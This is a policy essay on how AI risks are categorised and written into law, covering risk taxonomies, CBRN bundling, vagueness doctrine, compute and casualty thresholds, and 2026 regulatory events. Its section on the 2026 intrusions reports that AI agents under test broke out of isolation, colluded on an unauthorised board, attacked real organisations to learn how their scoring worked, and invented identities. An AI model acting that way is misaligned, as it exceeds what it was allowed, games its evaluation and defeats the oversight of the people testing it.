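Civil rights groups argue that rules for foundation models should cover harm to communities because it is already happening. The US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, left bias and discrimination out of its 2024 draft guidance on the misuse of such models. CDT and Data & Society replied that the institute was telling developers to "care less" about misuse that mostly hurts marginalised groups. They added that bias can itself be a tool of misuse, such as when someone retrains a model to produce propaganda against a minority. Tech Policy Press' *Without Accounting for Bias and Discrimination, AI Safety Standards Will Fall Short* cites NIST's own guidance on generative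 AI as a standard that lists harmful bias among the risks.

The opposing view is that discrimination, privacy and consumer law should handle these harms, because they depend on how somebody uses a model. An employer can use its applications and hiring results to find out whether its process disadvantages Black or Dalit applicants, which the developer of a general-purpose model usually cannot do. CDT and Data & Society partly support this view, warning that tests of a foundation model often fail to predict the risks of products that other companies build with it. A law limited to the largest models would also miss simpler software, as it would with voice cloning.

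For decisions about jobs and loans, the second position is stronger. The employer or bank chooses the tool, sees the outcomes and can stop using it, and applicants can already sue it under discrimination law. But an employer cannot retrain a model that has learned a prejudice against a dialect, and may not know to test for one. Colorado's law partly addresses this by requiring developers of decision tools to disclose known limitations to their customers. However, a developer that has never looked for a prejudice has none to disclose, so the duty would work better alongside a requirement to test.

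The argument for leaving these harms to other laws is much weaker when a model's safeguards fail in some languages. The developer decides which languages to include in safety training, and a hospital or school that buys the model cannot make up for a gap. These gaps also matter for weapons, because a request for help with one is just as dangerous in Zulu as in English. Legislators could require the largest developers to publish how often their safeguards fail in each language they advertise, which would avoid disputes over what counts as fair treatment. SB 53 does not require results by language.

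## Whether the threats form a well-defined set

The four threats cited in the debate about regulation (biological weapons, nuclear knowledge, impersonation and harms to communities) do not seem to form a natural group. If they did, people who catalogue AI risks would tend to group them this way independently. None of the main published lists does so, and some of the four threats appear on some lists but not others.

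### How five kinds of list came about

NIST's 2024 guidance on generative AI lists 12 risks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to environmental damage. A public working group identified them, according to NIST's draft. In the final version, NIST limited the list to risks with some existing evidence and left out speculative dangers from future systems.

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) lists 314 types of risk that governments and companies already restrict. According to *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), a safety benchmark based on the list, researchers extracted them by hand from eight government frameworks and 16 policies of nine AI companies. They sorted the types into 45 groups, then into 16 larger groups and finally into four. The list therefore reflects what rule-makers have thought about and can't include a danger that nobody has written a rule for.

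Researchers at MIT and elsewhere combined existing lists of AI risks into *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), which they keep up to date. The March 2026 version holds 1,725 risks from 74 documents, sorted into seven domains and 24 subdomains. One purpose was to clear up confusion over words. "Privacy", for example, can refer to a model leaking its training data or a government spying on its citizens, and the two problems need different remedies.

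The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The legal blog Inside Privacy explains that "systemic" here means broad harm to society from widespread use, a different meaning from the one in the EU AI Act. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel.

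AI companies have the shortest lists. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the safety policies of 12 developers and found that the policies concentrate on categories chosen in advance, such as hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* reports that the companies' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, names three areas of agreement: CBRN threats, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour.

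| List | Size | Biological and nuclear weapons | Impersonation | Harms to communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | 12 risks | One entry for all CBRN weapons | No entry of its own | Harmful bias; hateful content |
| AIR 2024 | 314 types in four broad groups | Content safety | Societal risks | Mainly legal and rights risks |
| Slattery and colleagues | 24 subdomains | One subdomain, shared with cyberattacks | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Unfair discrimination; unequal performance |
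| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Three categories with about eight headings | Biological and chemical risks | Criminal activity | No heading |
| Developers' frameworks | Usually two or three areas | CBRN, or part of it | Usually left out | Usually left out |

The headings for the international report come from an outline by IISD, a sustainable development institute. The report may cover a subject without giving it a heading. For instance, ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that the report's treatment of deepfakes includes fraud and extortion.

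Impersonation is hard to find in NIST's list because it is a method, and NIST sorts mostly by result. Content made to impersonate someone falls under "information integrity", and fake sexual images fall under "obscene, degrading, and/or abusive content". NIST discusses imitating a person's voice without permission under intellectual property. The same cloned voice could therefore come under different headings depending on whether a scammer or an advertiser used it.

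### How much the lists overlap

Slattery and colleagues found that the 74 documents covered an average of eight of the 24 subdomains, and that none covered all of them. In their tables, NIST's list covers 10 subdomains, while AIR 2024 and the 2025 edition of the international report each cover 11. Eighteen subdomains appear in at least one of these three lists, but only four appear in all three: unfair discrimination, privacy, large-scale disinformation and surveillance, and cyberattacks and weapons.

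Any two of these lists share six subdomains. Two lists of the same length drawn at random would share about five, and three such lists would share about two, so the agreement is only slightly better than chance.

The true overlap is probably somewhat larger, because the one reviewer who coded each risk put it only in the subdomain that fitted best. NIST, for example, is not listed under "unequal performance", although it discusses languages in which models do worse. The researchers have not yet tested whether outsiders would sort the risks in the same way. The repository does not record how likely or severe each risk is, so how often a risk appears on these lists does not show how important it is.

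The coding also shows that people describe the four threats differently. Human decisions are the stated cause of 76% of the risks in the cyberattacks and weapons category and 81% of those in the fraud category. For unfair discrimination, the AI system is the stated cause in 71% of cases, and the harm is described as unintended in 78%. Three of the four threats are mostly deliberate uses of a model, while harm to communities is mostly unplanned. A rule for screening suspicious users may help with the first three, but it will do little to stop a model from underrating a dialect.

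### Six questions for a threat

Meat inspection addresses a well-defined risk. According to *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025), European regulators identified the risk as one to public health and chose to measure it by the presence of bacteria such as salmonella. An inspector knows what to look for, and a second inspector can check the result.

Six questions set a similar standard for AI threats:

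1. Who would cause the harm?
2. By what route would the model contribute to it?
3. What is the harm, and who suffers it?
4. What is the baseline without the model?
5. Is there a published way to measure the model's contribution that outsiders can repeat?
6. Is there a known defence?

The questions about baseline and defence come from the marginal-risk framework. The measurement question is stricter than usual, because a test that only a government can run doesn't help anyone else judge the claim.

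| Question | Biological weapons | Nuclear knowledge | Impersonation | Harms to communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Route | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Baseline | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Measurement | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Defence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |

These verdicts are judgements, and a reasonable person could change several of the "partly" cells. Biological weapons rate well because researchers have described the likely attacker and the stages of an attack in detail. The threat rates only "partly" on baseline and measurement because the trials compared people on separate tasks, not on a whole attack.

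The nuclear knowledge threat has no single actor, because the person who prompts a model to disclose information may not be the one who uses it. Building a weapon also still requires obtaining the nuclear material. The Livermore experiment gives a baseline only for trained physicists. Measurement is marked "no" because of secrecy.

Impersonation falls short only on baseline and measurement, because the fraud statistics do not isolate what AI adds.

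Harms to communities are the only category marked "yes" for measurement, because anyone with access to a model can repeat a matched-prompt audit. The category is weakest on its baseline, which is disputed. It also covers harms from both propagandists and unbalanced training data, so only part of it has a clear actor.

A narrower description would be much better defined. One example is the claim that a company's recruitment model ranks Dalit applicants below equally qualified applicants from other castes. The company is responsible, the rejected applicants are harmed, equal treatment is the stated baseline, an audit can measure the gap, and the company can stop using the model. Most of the vagueness therefore comes from the label "harms to particular communities", and the individual harms it covers can be described quite precisely.

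A clear definition also doesn't show how serious a threat is. Fry argues that some AI technologies create uncertainties too deep for anyone to calculate a probability, and that decisions about what counts as a risk tend to favour the interests of dominant groups. A test that favours measured threats could make this worse by neglecting harms that nobody has paid to measure, such as fraud against migrants. The audits of hiring models show that researchers can fill such gaps in the evidence when they have access to the models and the money to test them.

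### The CBRN bundle

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would not all get the same verdicts, because the obstacles to them differ and the public evidence about AI is uneven across them.

| Weapon | Main obstacle besides knowledge | How the harm spreads | Public evidence on help from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | Getting restricted ingredients and producing enough | Limited to people exposed | Some, often reported together with biology |
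| Biological | Skilled laboratory work | From person to person, if the disease is contagious | Benchmarks, planning exercises and a laboratory trial |
| Radiological | Getting a strong radioactive source | Limited mainly to the contaminated area | Very little |
| Nuclear | Getting plutonium or enriched uranium | Blast, fire and fallout over a wide area | Closed government tests |

NIST's entry shows how the label can hide these differences. Its heading covers all four types of weapon, but the studies it discusses concern only chemical and biological threats. NIST had promised to include only risks with an evidence base, so it seems to have included radiological and nuclear weapons because they are part of the acronym CBRN. The same may be true of the statutes.

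*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* has the same problem. It rates CBRN as a single risk on seven scales, but works out the steps from model to harm only for biological weapons. It also classes the reach of CBRN risk as "internalized", which it defines as having consequences mostly for the people directly involved, although an epidemic would spread beyond them. The paper calls the usual ways of sorting catastrophic AI risks "fairly subjective".

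Some organisations have begun to separate these threats. The international report's heading covers only biological and chemical risks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks those two together and puts nuclear and radiological risks in a separate group for further research.

There are still reasons to group the four kinds of weapon together. Many of the same officials deal with them, a filter for dangerous requests can cover all four, and a law that named only two might seem to permit help with the others. These reasons support a broad prohibition, but they don't justify treating evidence about one weapon as evidence about another. A developer that reports a low "CBRN risk" should therefore say which of the four it tested.

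### Meta's conditions for a threat worth covering

Meta tried to settle the question with explicit conditions for entry. Its *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025, covers an outcome only if it meets all four:

- it is plausible, meaning that Meta can trace a causal path to it and simulate at least one scenario along that path;
- it is catastrophic, with devastating effects on a large scale;
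- it is "net new", meaning that nobody could achieve it at that scale, with those resources or at that cost using existing tools;
- it is instantaneous or irremediable, so that its effects come at once or nobody can feasibly undo them.

Meta settled on two areas, cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. The conditions make it harder to add a danger just because it sounds frightening, and the "net new" condition makes marginal risk a requirement for inclusion.

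The single cloned-voice call to a grandmother falls outside Meta's list because its effects are small, however much they hurt her. But Meta's cybersecurity area includes widespread economic damage from large-scale scams. Such scams can be "net new" just because they are cheaper, since that condition takes cost into account. Impersonation is therefore on Meta's list when it is automated and large enough, although most of the fraud that victims report falls short of that.

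Slow harms fit the last condition poorly. A model that gives poorer answers in one language may disadvantage millions of people over ten years, but the effects are gradual and the developer could correct the model at any time. An AI hiring system that repeated an old prejudice would also fail the "net new" condition, because human recruiters already discriminate on a large scale. Nuclear knowledge comes closer to meeting the conditions because the outcome would be catastrophic, but a company without access to secret information would struggle to simulate the path to it.

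More generally, the requirement for a simulated scenario keeps a new kind of danger off the list until an expert thinks of it or an incident reveals it, because Meta can simulate only what somebody has already imagined.

### The intrusions by AI agents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seem to have done so mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

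At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that a malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. The agent that invented identities during AISI's tests is part of the same series of incidents. In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models after further incidents, including one in which agents had probed US government websites.

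Senator Hawley opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach. In late September the United States announced a channel with China for communicating about AI incidents, and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The timing suggests that the intrusions influenced the channel and the accord, but both governments had other reasons to act.

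These events were cyberattacks and, to varying degrees, losses of control, neither of which is among the four threats. So the four are a poor summary of what worried governments in 2026. The statutory lists did better, since California's has named both dangers since 2025. But the intrusions would not have counted as catastrophes under California's law, because the published accounts describe no deaths and no damage close to its threshold.

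The research lists covered these intrusions less well. In Slattery and colleagues' scheme, the Hugging Face attack belongs partly to cyberattacks, partly to AI systems that pursue their own goals, and partly to risks from several agents acting together. Only 7% of the 74 documents mention that last kind of risk. The documents also place 62% of risks after a system's release and only 13% before it, but these intrusions happened during tests. NIST's 2024 list has no entry for loss of control because of its rule against speculative risks.

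Some people had foreseen the problem, and both Amodei and Biden's executive order raised loss of control in 2023. But the warnings lacked details that would have helped a testing team, such as that hundreds of agents might cooperate to learn how a program was grading them.

### Military uses already under way

Before any of these incidents, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argued in *Mind the Gap* that the attention to CBRN weapons was itself a danger. They say that a "fixation on hypothetical CBRN weapons" has hidden how armed forces already use AI for intelligence, surveillance and target selection.

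They start with the rules that came out of concern about CBRN. Almost no model of the time exceeded the 2023 executive order's computing thresholds, so its reporting duties left out the models that armed forces were adopting. They add that limits on releasing model weights do not stop an attacker from extracting training data by querying a closed model.

They also want policymakers to keep personal data out of the training of commercial models, and to consider separating military AI from those models altogether. Developers train commercial models on large amounts of information about ordinary people, which can also help to identify and locate a target. An enemy could use a commercial model this way, and so could a government against its own citizens.

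The most serious cases they cite are Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, systems that the Israeli military used in Gaza. They link these systems to many civilian deaths but acknowledge that none is a foundation model. Their evidence on foundation models in 2024 consisted mostly of proposals and sales pitches, such as a suggestion that the image generator DALL-E could help Pentagon computers recognise battlefield conditions. The Gaza cases are therefore good evidence that AI targeting can endanger civilians, but weaker evidence about the models that frontier laws cover.

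It is also hard to show that concern about CBRN caused the neglect. Governments have their own reasons for not regulating their armed forces and might have left military uses out of these laws even if nobody had mentioned biological weapons. SB 53, for example, excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk.

But Khlaaf and colleagues are right about the omission. Military targeting would do about as well on the six questions as nuclear knowledge. The actor and the harm are clear, and the laws of war provide a defence, at least in theory. Secrecy makes measurement difficult. If nuclear knowledge is defined well enough to be on a list of dangers, a lack of definition cannot be the reason for leaving out military targeting.

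### A short fixed list or an open one

People who prefer a short fixed list can argue that good evidence is expensive to gather. The laboratory trial of 2025 was expensive and covered only one stage of one threat. No developer could study all 24 of the repository's subdomains in that depth, let alone its 1,725 risks. With a short list, developers know which tests to prepare, and outsiders can compare one year's results with the next.

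Slattery and colleagues suggest that companies use the 24 subdomains as a checklist when they review a design. That would help a team notice a danger it had overlooked. But a company could write a paragraph about each subdomain without investigating any of them.

The case for an open list is that people may use technology in unexpected ways once they have it. *Uncertainty in Future Risks and Benefits*, by NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, points out that technical tests cannot anticipate everything people will do with a model. It gives the example of schoolchildren who make fake videos of their classmates. A test could have shown in advance that a model could produce such a video, but not that the practice would spread through schools. NTIA therefore wants policymakers to keep monitoring risks and revise their plans as conditions change.

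Most of the 12 developers that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. The scores reflect written promises, so some developers may do more in practice. But a developer that tests only for the dangers on its list will find others mainly by accident, as OpenAI did in July 2026.

The two approaches can work together if each has its own task. A short list suits expensive pre-release tests, where a developer needs to know exactly what to measure. An open category suits incident reporting, where the developer only has to describe what happened. Hugging Face could report a break-in before anybody had decided whether to call it a cyberattack or a loss of control.

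## How vague risk categories complicate rule-writing

Lawmakers have to describe the dangers they want to regulate in words that a developer can follow and a court can apply. Several phrases in current laws and bills, such as "materially contribute" and "expert-level", have no settled meaning for AI. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the regulation of frontier AI, starting with the need to define harms and acceptable risks.

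### Fair notice in American law

American courts can strike down a law because it is too vague. The Constitution requires "due process of law" before the government punishes anyone, and the Supreme Court takes this to include fair notice, so people must be able to find out in advance what a law forbids. In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the Court objected to laws whose meaning people of "common intelligence" have to guess. In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), it added that a vague law lets officials enforce it as they please and can deter people from legal speech.

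Montana had such a law in the 1990s. The state had no numerical daytime speed limit for cars on its highways, and drivers had to go no faster than was "reasonable and proper". An officer ticketed a man for driving at 85 miles an hour. In 1998 the Montana Supreme Court threw out the conviction and struck down the rule, because drivers had to guess what speed was too fast and each officer could decide for himself. The legislature then set a limit of 75.

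Courts tolerate more vagueness in business regulations than in criminal laws. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court reasoned that companies can plan ahead and ask the authorities what a rule means. It demanded the most precision from laws that might restrict speech. SB 53 carries civil penalties and applies to a few companies with large legal departments, so a vagueness challenge would probably fail, but developers would still have to work out what its terms mean.

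Vagueness is a bigger problem for the bill to ban superintelligence. Under Senator Sanders's plan, executives who broke the law could go to prison for decades, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Crowell & Moring list the ability to get into secured systems without authorisation among the bill's criteria for superintelligence. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 already had that ability. An executive would therefore need to know how many of the criteria a system must meet, and to what degree, before building it becomes a crime.

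In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a law that lengthened prison sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes that presented "a serious potential risk of physical injury". The law required judges to imagine a typical version of each crime and estimate how dangerous it was. The Court added that it saw no problem with laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what somebody actually did.

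Frontier-model laws fall somewhere between these two situations, because the model is real and testable but the attack it might assist is hypothetical. A developer contesting a penalty could argue that estimating the danger of a hypothetical attack is the exercise the Court rejected. The government could answer that the developer had a specific model it could have examined.

### Precise rules and broad standards

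Lawyers distinguish between rules, which settle in advance what people must do, and standards, which leave part of that decision until afterwards. A speed limit of 75 is a rule, while a requirement to drive at a "reasonable and proper" speed is a standard. The economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that a rule takes more work to write, because somebody has to determine the right answer beforehand, while a standard takes more work to apply, because somebody has to do so in every case. Rules are therefore worth writing for things that happen often and in much the same way, such as driving.

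Companies release only a few frontier models each year, and each can do things that the previous ones could not. By Kaplow's reasoning, this favours standards over rules. But lawmakers most want to prevent an epidemic, and a court ruling on what the developer should have done would come too late. This is a good reason to tell developers in advance what they must do, even if the rule turns out to be crude.

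### One model under three texts

Hong and colleagues estimated that novices succeed at a typical laboratory task 1.4 times as often with mid-2025 models as without them (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). Suppose a company uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model with about the same effect. Whether that model legally counts as dangerous depends on a few words in each text.

Executive Order 14110, now revoked, included a test of whether a model could "substantially" lower the barrier for non-experts who want a CBRN weapon, but it set no figure for "substantially". The table shows how much the choice of figure would matter. Its probabilities are approximated from the published interval, assuming the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

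| Possible meaning of "substantially" | Probability that the model meets it |
|---|---|
| Any improvement at all | 86% |
| Success at least 1.25 times as often | 65% |
| Success at least twice as often | 14% |
| Success at least three times as often | 1% |

Suppose the government sets the threshold at a doubling of a novice's success. If officials must show that the model probably doubles it, they fail, because the probability is only 14%. If the developer must show with 95% confidence that the model does not, the developer also fails, because that probability is only 86%. Whether the model passes would therefore depend on who has the burden of proof, even though the trial results are the same.

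Officials would also have to decide what to measure. Suppose a novice has a 10% chance at each of three tasks, and success at one does not affect the others, so his chance of completing all three is 0.1%. If the model raises each chance to 14%, his chance of completing all three nearly triples, to about 0.27%, but about 997 novices in 1,000 would still fail. The real trial also gives a reason to distrust the multiplication, since slightly fewer people completed all three core tasks with AI than without it.

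SB 53 refers to "expert-level assistance", and the figure of 1.4 is little help in applying that phrase because it measures what novices achieved rather than the quality of the advice. Models score far above specialists on the Virology Capabilities Test, so their help looks expert. But in the laboratory trial, they often recommended the wrong materials, which a good specialist would seldom do. The phrase could also mean that a model helps a beginner as much as a human expert would. To test that, researchers would need a third group of novices with a human tutor, which the 2025 trial did not have.

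Both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act also require that the developer's model "materially contribute" to the deaths or the damage. Whether it did depends on the whole attack, including obtaining the materials and carrying out the release, so trials of separate laboratory tasks can't settle the question. A court might borrow from securities law, where the Supreme Court held in *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988) that whether an uncertain event is material to investors depends on both its probability and its size. By analogy, a small increase in the chance of an epidemic could be material, even if the same increase in the chance of a burglary would not be, because an epidemic might kill so many people.

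A trial with an internet-only group helps apply the FRONTIER Act's phrase "publicly available" only if the phrase refers to what the assistance achieves. If it refers to the advice itself, a lawyer could search for the same advice elsewhere, and a model's comment on one user's failed experiment would count as unavailable even if it didn't help him.

| Deciding words | Text | Evidence needed | Result for this model |
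|---|---|---|---|
| "Substantially" | Executive Order 14110 | A trial with novices, plus an agreed size of effect and burden of proof | Covered if a small gain is enough, probably not if it takes a doubling |
| "Expert-level" | SB 53 | Comparison with specialists, as test-takers or as tutors | Covered on test scores, doubtful on laboratory advice |
| "Materially contribute" | SB 53 and FRONTIER Act | An estimate of the chance of a whole attack with and without the model | Unknown |
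| "Publicly available" | FRONTIER Act | A search for the same advice, or a trial against the internet alone | Covered if the advice is new, doubtful if the advice must also work |

In California, a large developer has to publish a safety framework because of its model's size and its revenue. The definition of catastrophic risk only determines which dangers the framework must address. The definition would matter more under the FRONTIER Act, where the Secretary of Commerce could halt a model for an "imminent catastrophic risk". The US House text defines this as "a present or impending catastrophic risk" but gives no time frame for "impending".

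### Computing power and the biological models that Europe may miss

Lawmakers can avoid some of these arguments by setting a threshold for the number of operations used in training. A developer can work out that number before training starts, and no official has to judge how dangerous the model is. Supporters usually defend the threshold as a way to pick out the models worth a closer look.

A computing-power threshold fails mainly because it measures what goes into a model rather than what the model can do. As developers find more efficient methods, a later model can reach the same ability with less computing power. The FRONTIER Act requires the Commerce Department to review its threshold at least every two years and consider such advances. But the bill lets the department only raise the threshold, although greater efficiency is a reason to lower it.

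Biological models are the clearest example of what a threshold can miss. Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law*, points to the European Commission's guidelines on which models count as general-purpose under the AI Act. A model normally has to use more than 10^23 operations in training and be able to generate language, or turn text into images or video. ESM3-large, a model that designs proteins, took about 10^24 operations, but it doesn't meet the second condition because it generates sequences of amino acids.

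The second condition matters because only a general-purpose model can be classified as having systemic risk. A biological model that is not general-purpose therefore cannot be classified that way, even though the Code of Practice names biological attacks as a systemic risk.

Hopkins suggests two ways for the EU's AI Office to close the gap. It could declare protein and DNA sequences a kind of language, since the guidelines do not require the language to be human. Or it could use a provision for models that fail the usual conditions but "exceptionally" show significant generality. She argues that ESM3-large is general within biology because it combines knowledge of a protein's sequence, structure and function.

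The second route is more convincing. The guidelines give "natural language" as their example, so a company that relied on the ordinary meaning of "language" would have a fair complaint if the term were stretched to cover protein sequences, however useful engineers find the metaphor. Hopkins asks for a public clarification, which either route needs because developers cannot predict case-by-case decisions. Coverage would also bring fewer duties than her warning suggests. At 10^24 operations, ESM3-large is still below the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk, so the Commission would have to designate it individually.

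The guidelines leave out biological models because of how officials worded them. Officials do not seem to have excluded these models after weighing the thin evidence about what experts could do with them. Some critics fear that rules covering such models would hold back useful research. Biden's order would have covered ESM3-large because it had a separate threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The model falls below the threshold in the American state laws by a factor of 100.

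### Thresholds that developers write

A law can instead require each developer to decide which abilities would make its model too dangerous to release without stronger protection. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists such capability thresholds among the common components of 12 companies' policies. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, starts by identifying the capability levels at which a model may pose severe risks. SB 53 builds on these policies, and so would the FRONTIER Act, which would require developers to publish the risk thresholds they use.

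The main problem with company-set thresholds is that the regulated company writes the test it has to pass. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and a coalition of other organisations told Senate leaders in September that the government, "not AI companies", must set the standards. Company thresholds are also not necessarily more precise than a statute, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds for help to novices still depend on how much help counts as a lot.

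Under SB 53, a large developer can face a penalty for breaking its own framework, which gives developers an incentive to make vague promises. Prosecutors would have a number to check if a company promised to add safeguards once novices succeed twice as often with its model's help, but not if it promised to act on "significant" help.

Developers defend the approach by saying that they know their models best and can revise a threshold in weeks when a new test appears, while a legislature may need years. The FRONTIER Act would add some outside pressure. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment, and an independent auditor would check every year whether a large developer had followed its own framework.

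### Casualty figures

The American laws' thresholds of "more than 50 people" and "more than $1 billion" are precise when applied to a disaster that has already happened, but a developer has to apply them beforehand, when the number of victims is a guess. The laws set no minimum probability for the disaster. A one in ten chance of 60 deaths and a one in a million chance of 60 million deaths both involve more than 50 people, though the expected number of deaths is 6 in the first case and 60 in the second. The only guide to whether either risk counts is the phrase "foreseeable and material".

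The cutoff can also produce arbitrary results. An attack that seriously injured 50 people would fall outside the definition, but one that seriously injured 51 would fall within it. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), none of the 2026 break-ins did harm on that scale, so they do not show how a court would apply the figures.

The argument for a numerical threshold is that it keeps small harms out of a law meant for disasters and gives everybody a common measure. Researchers have started to use it. Stephen Casper, a co-author of a Harvard study of AI-assisted terrorism, explains in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that his team defined a major incident by the same two figures because frontier AI laws use them. This makes the research easier to apply to the laws, but both may then exclude an attack with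 40 victims.

### A duty of care

In September 2026, senators from both parties discussed a broader approach. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes talks led by John Thune, the Republican majority leader, with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Developers of the most advanced models would owe a duty of care, which would require them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

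US senators considered letting the Secretary of Commerce demand proof that a developer was taking "reasonable steps", according to Reuters (*US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). They had published no text, and the talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

American courts have long decided whether doctors, drivers and manufacturers took reasonable care. Judge Learned Hand gave a well-known version of the test in 1947, under which a precaution is reasonable if its burden is less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that harm.

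Experts disagree about the probability of harm from AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that an epidemic would cost $1 trillion and that a safeguard costing $1 million a year would reduce the risk by one thousandth. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of answers put the yearly risk at 0.005% or lower, and another quarter put it at 1% or higher. At 0.005%, the safeguard prevents $50,000 of expected loss a year, so a developer can reasonably leave it out. At 1%, it prevents $10 million, so leaving it out is negligent. A developer could find qualified experts to support either conclusion.

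In medicine, courts judge whether care was reasonable by asking what competent doctors usually do. Frontier developers are so few, and their methods so new, that courts have less settled practice to compare them with. A duty of care could even discourage a company from being the first to adopt a safeguard if rivals' lower standards still counted as reasonable.

Supporters of a duty to take reasonable care argue, with good reason, that it covers dangers nobody foresaw. A list of specific risks would probably not have mentioned the cooperation among agents in the Hugging Face attack, but the duty would have applied to it from the first day.

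### A hazard scale set by agencies

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy proposal from November, would have federal agencies sort models into hazard levels and specify the safeguards for each. NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would together write the scale, which would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. They would check it against real incidents and publish it within six months. Federal examiners with full access to the models would then work inside the companies.

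The proposal is modeled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. It argues that developers currently write their own standards "with virtually no oversight", which leaves regulators with nothing to enforce and courts unsure how to assign liability. A similar scale for AI models would also give fair notice, because a company that knew its model's level could look up what it had to do.

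A nuclear facility's category depends largely on the type and amount of radioactive material it holds, which an inspector can measure. AI models have no comparable unit, and this is the main weakness of the scale. Benchmark scores did not predict success in the laboratory, and six months is too short for a new trial with novices, so the first version of the scale would have to rest mainly on expert judgement.

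The scale would still be better than leaving the judgement to each company, because all developers would face the same judgement and could criticise it in public. Biosafety levels also rely partly on judgement, and laboratories can follow them. The scale would help much less if the agencies kept secret the tests used to set a model's level.

The five methods treat the model from the worked example quite differently.

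| Method | Who decides | When the developer knows | Treatment of the model that helps novices 1.4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Nobody needs to judge, only to count | Before training | Covered, whatever its effect |
| Developers' thresholds | The company | When it writes its framework | Depends on the company's wording |
| Casualty figures | The company at first, then a regulator or court | For certain only after a disaster | Unclear, since the trial did not measure deaths |
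| Duty of care | The Secretary of Commerce or a court | After it has chosen its safeguards | Covered, with a dispute over what care is reasonable |
| Hazard scale | Federal agencies | Once the agencies publish the scale and test the model | Depends on how the agencies treat uncertain results |

### The export control of June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US government imposed an export control on Anthropic's two most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which forced the company to cut off access to them. The government published no standard for stopping a model's release. TAG24's *CIA Director John Ratcliffe describes advanced AI as "digital nuclear weapons"* calls the cutoff the first time a government has forced the withdrawal of a frontier model, and reports that the orders came with "very little explanation". Two weeks later, the government let a restricted group of American partners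 use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 stayed offline.

Ratcliffe tacitly defended the policy in a speech at the end of June. He said it was "not misplaced" to compare the abilities of frontier models to digital nuclear weapons. The comparison shows how seriously he takes those abilities, but a developer could not use it to tell which of its models the government would allow.

President Trump signed his order on voluntary testing ten days before the export control. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licences or advance approval for new models. Critics described what followed as licensing in all but name. On the day the government relaxed the control on Mythos 5, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 with very limited access and agreed to let officials vet its customers one by one. The timing suggests the episode influenced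 OpenAI, though the company may have had other reasons.

The vagueness doctrine might not have helped Anthropic much. Fair notice mainly protects people from punishment for past conduct, and this order governed the company's future conduct. Export law also gives officials unusual freedom. If the government relied on the main export-control statute, passed in 2018, its decision was exempt from the usual requirements to explain rules in public and defend them in court. A company can still bring a constitutional claim.

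The voluntary programme did not supply the missing standard. In July, Hess (2026) listed the definition of a frontier model among the open questions in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*. The finished framework was confidential, so in October Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers.

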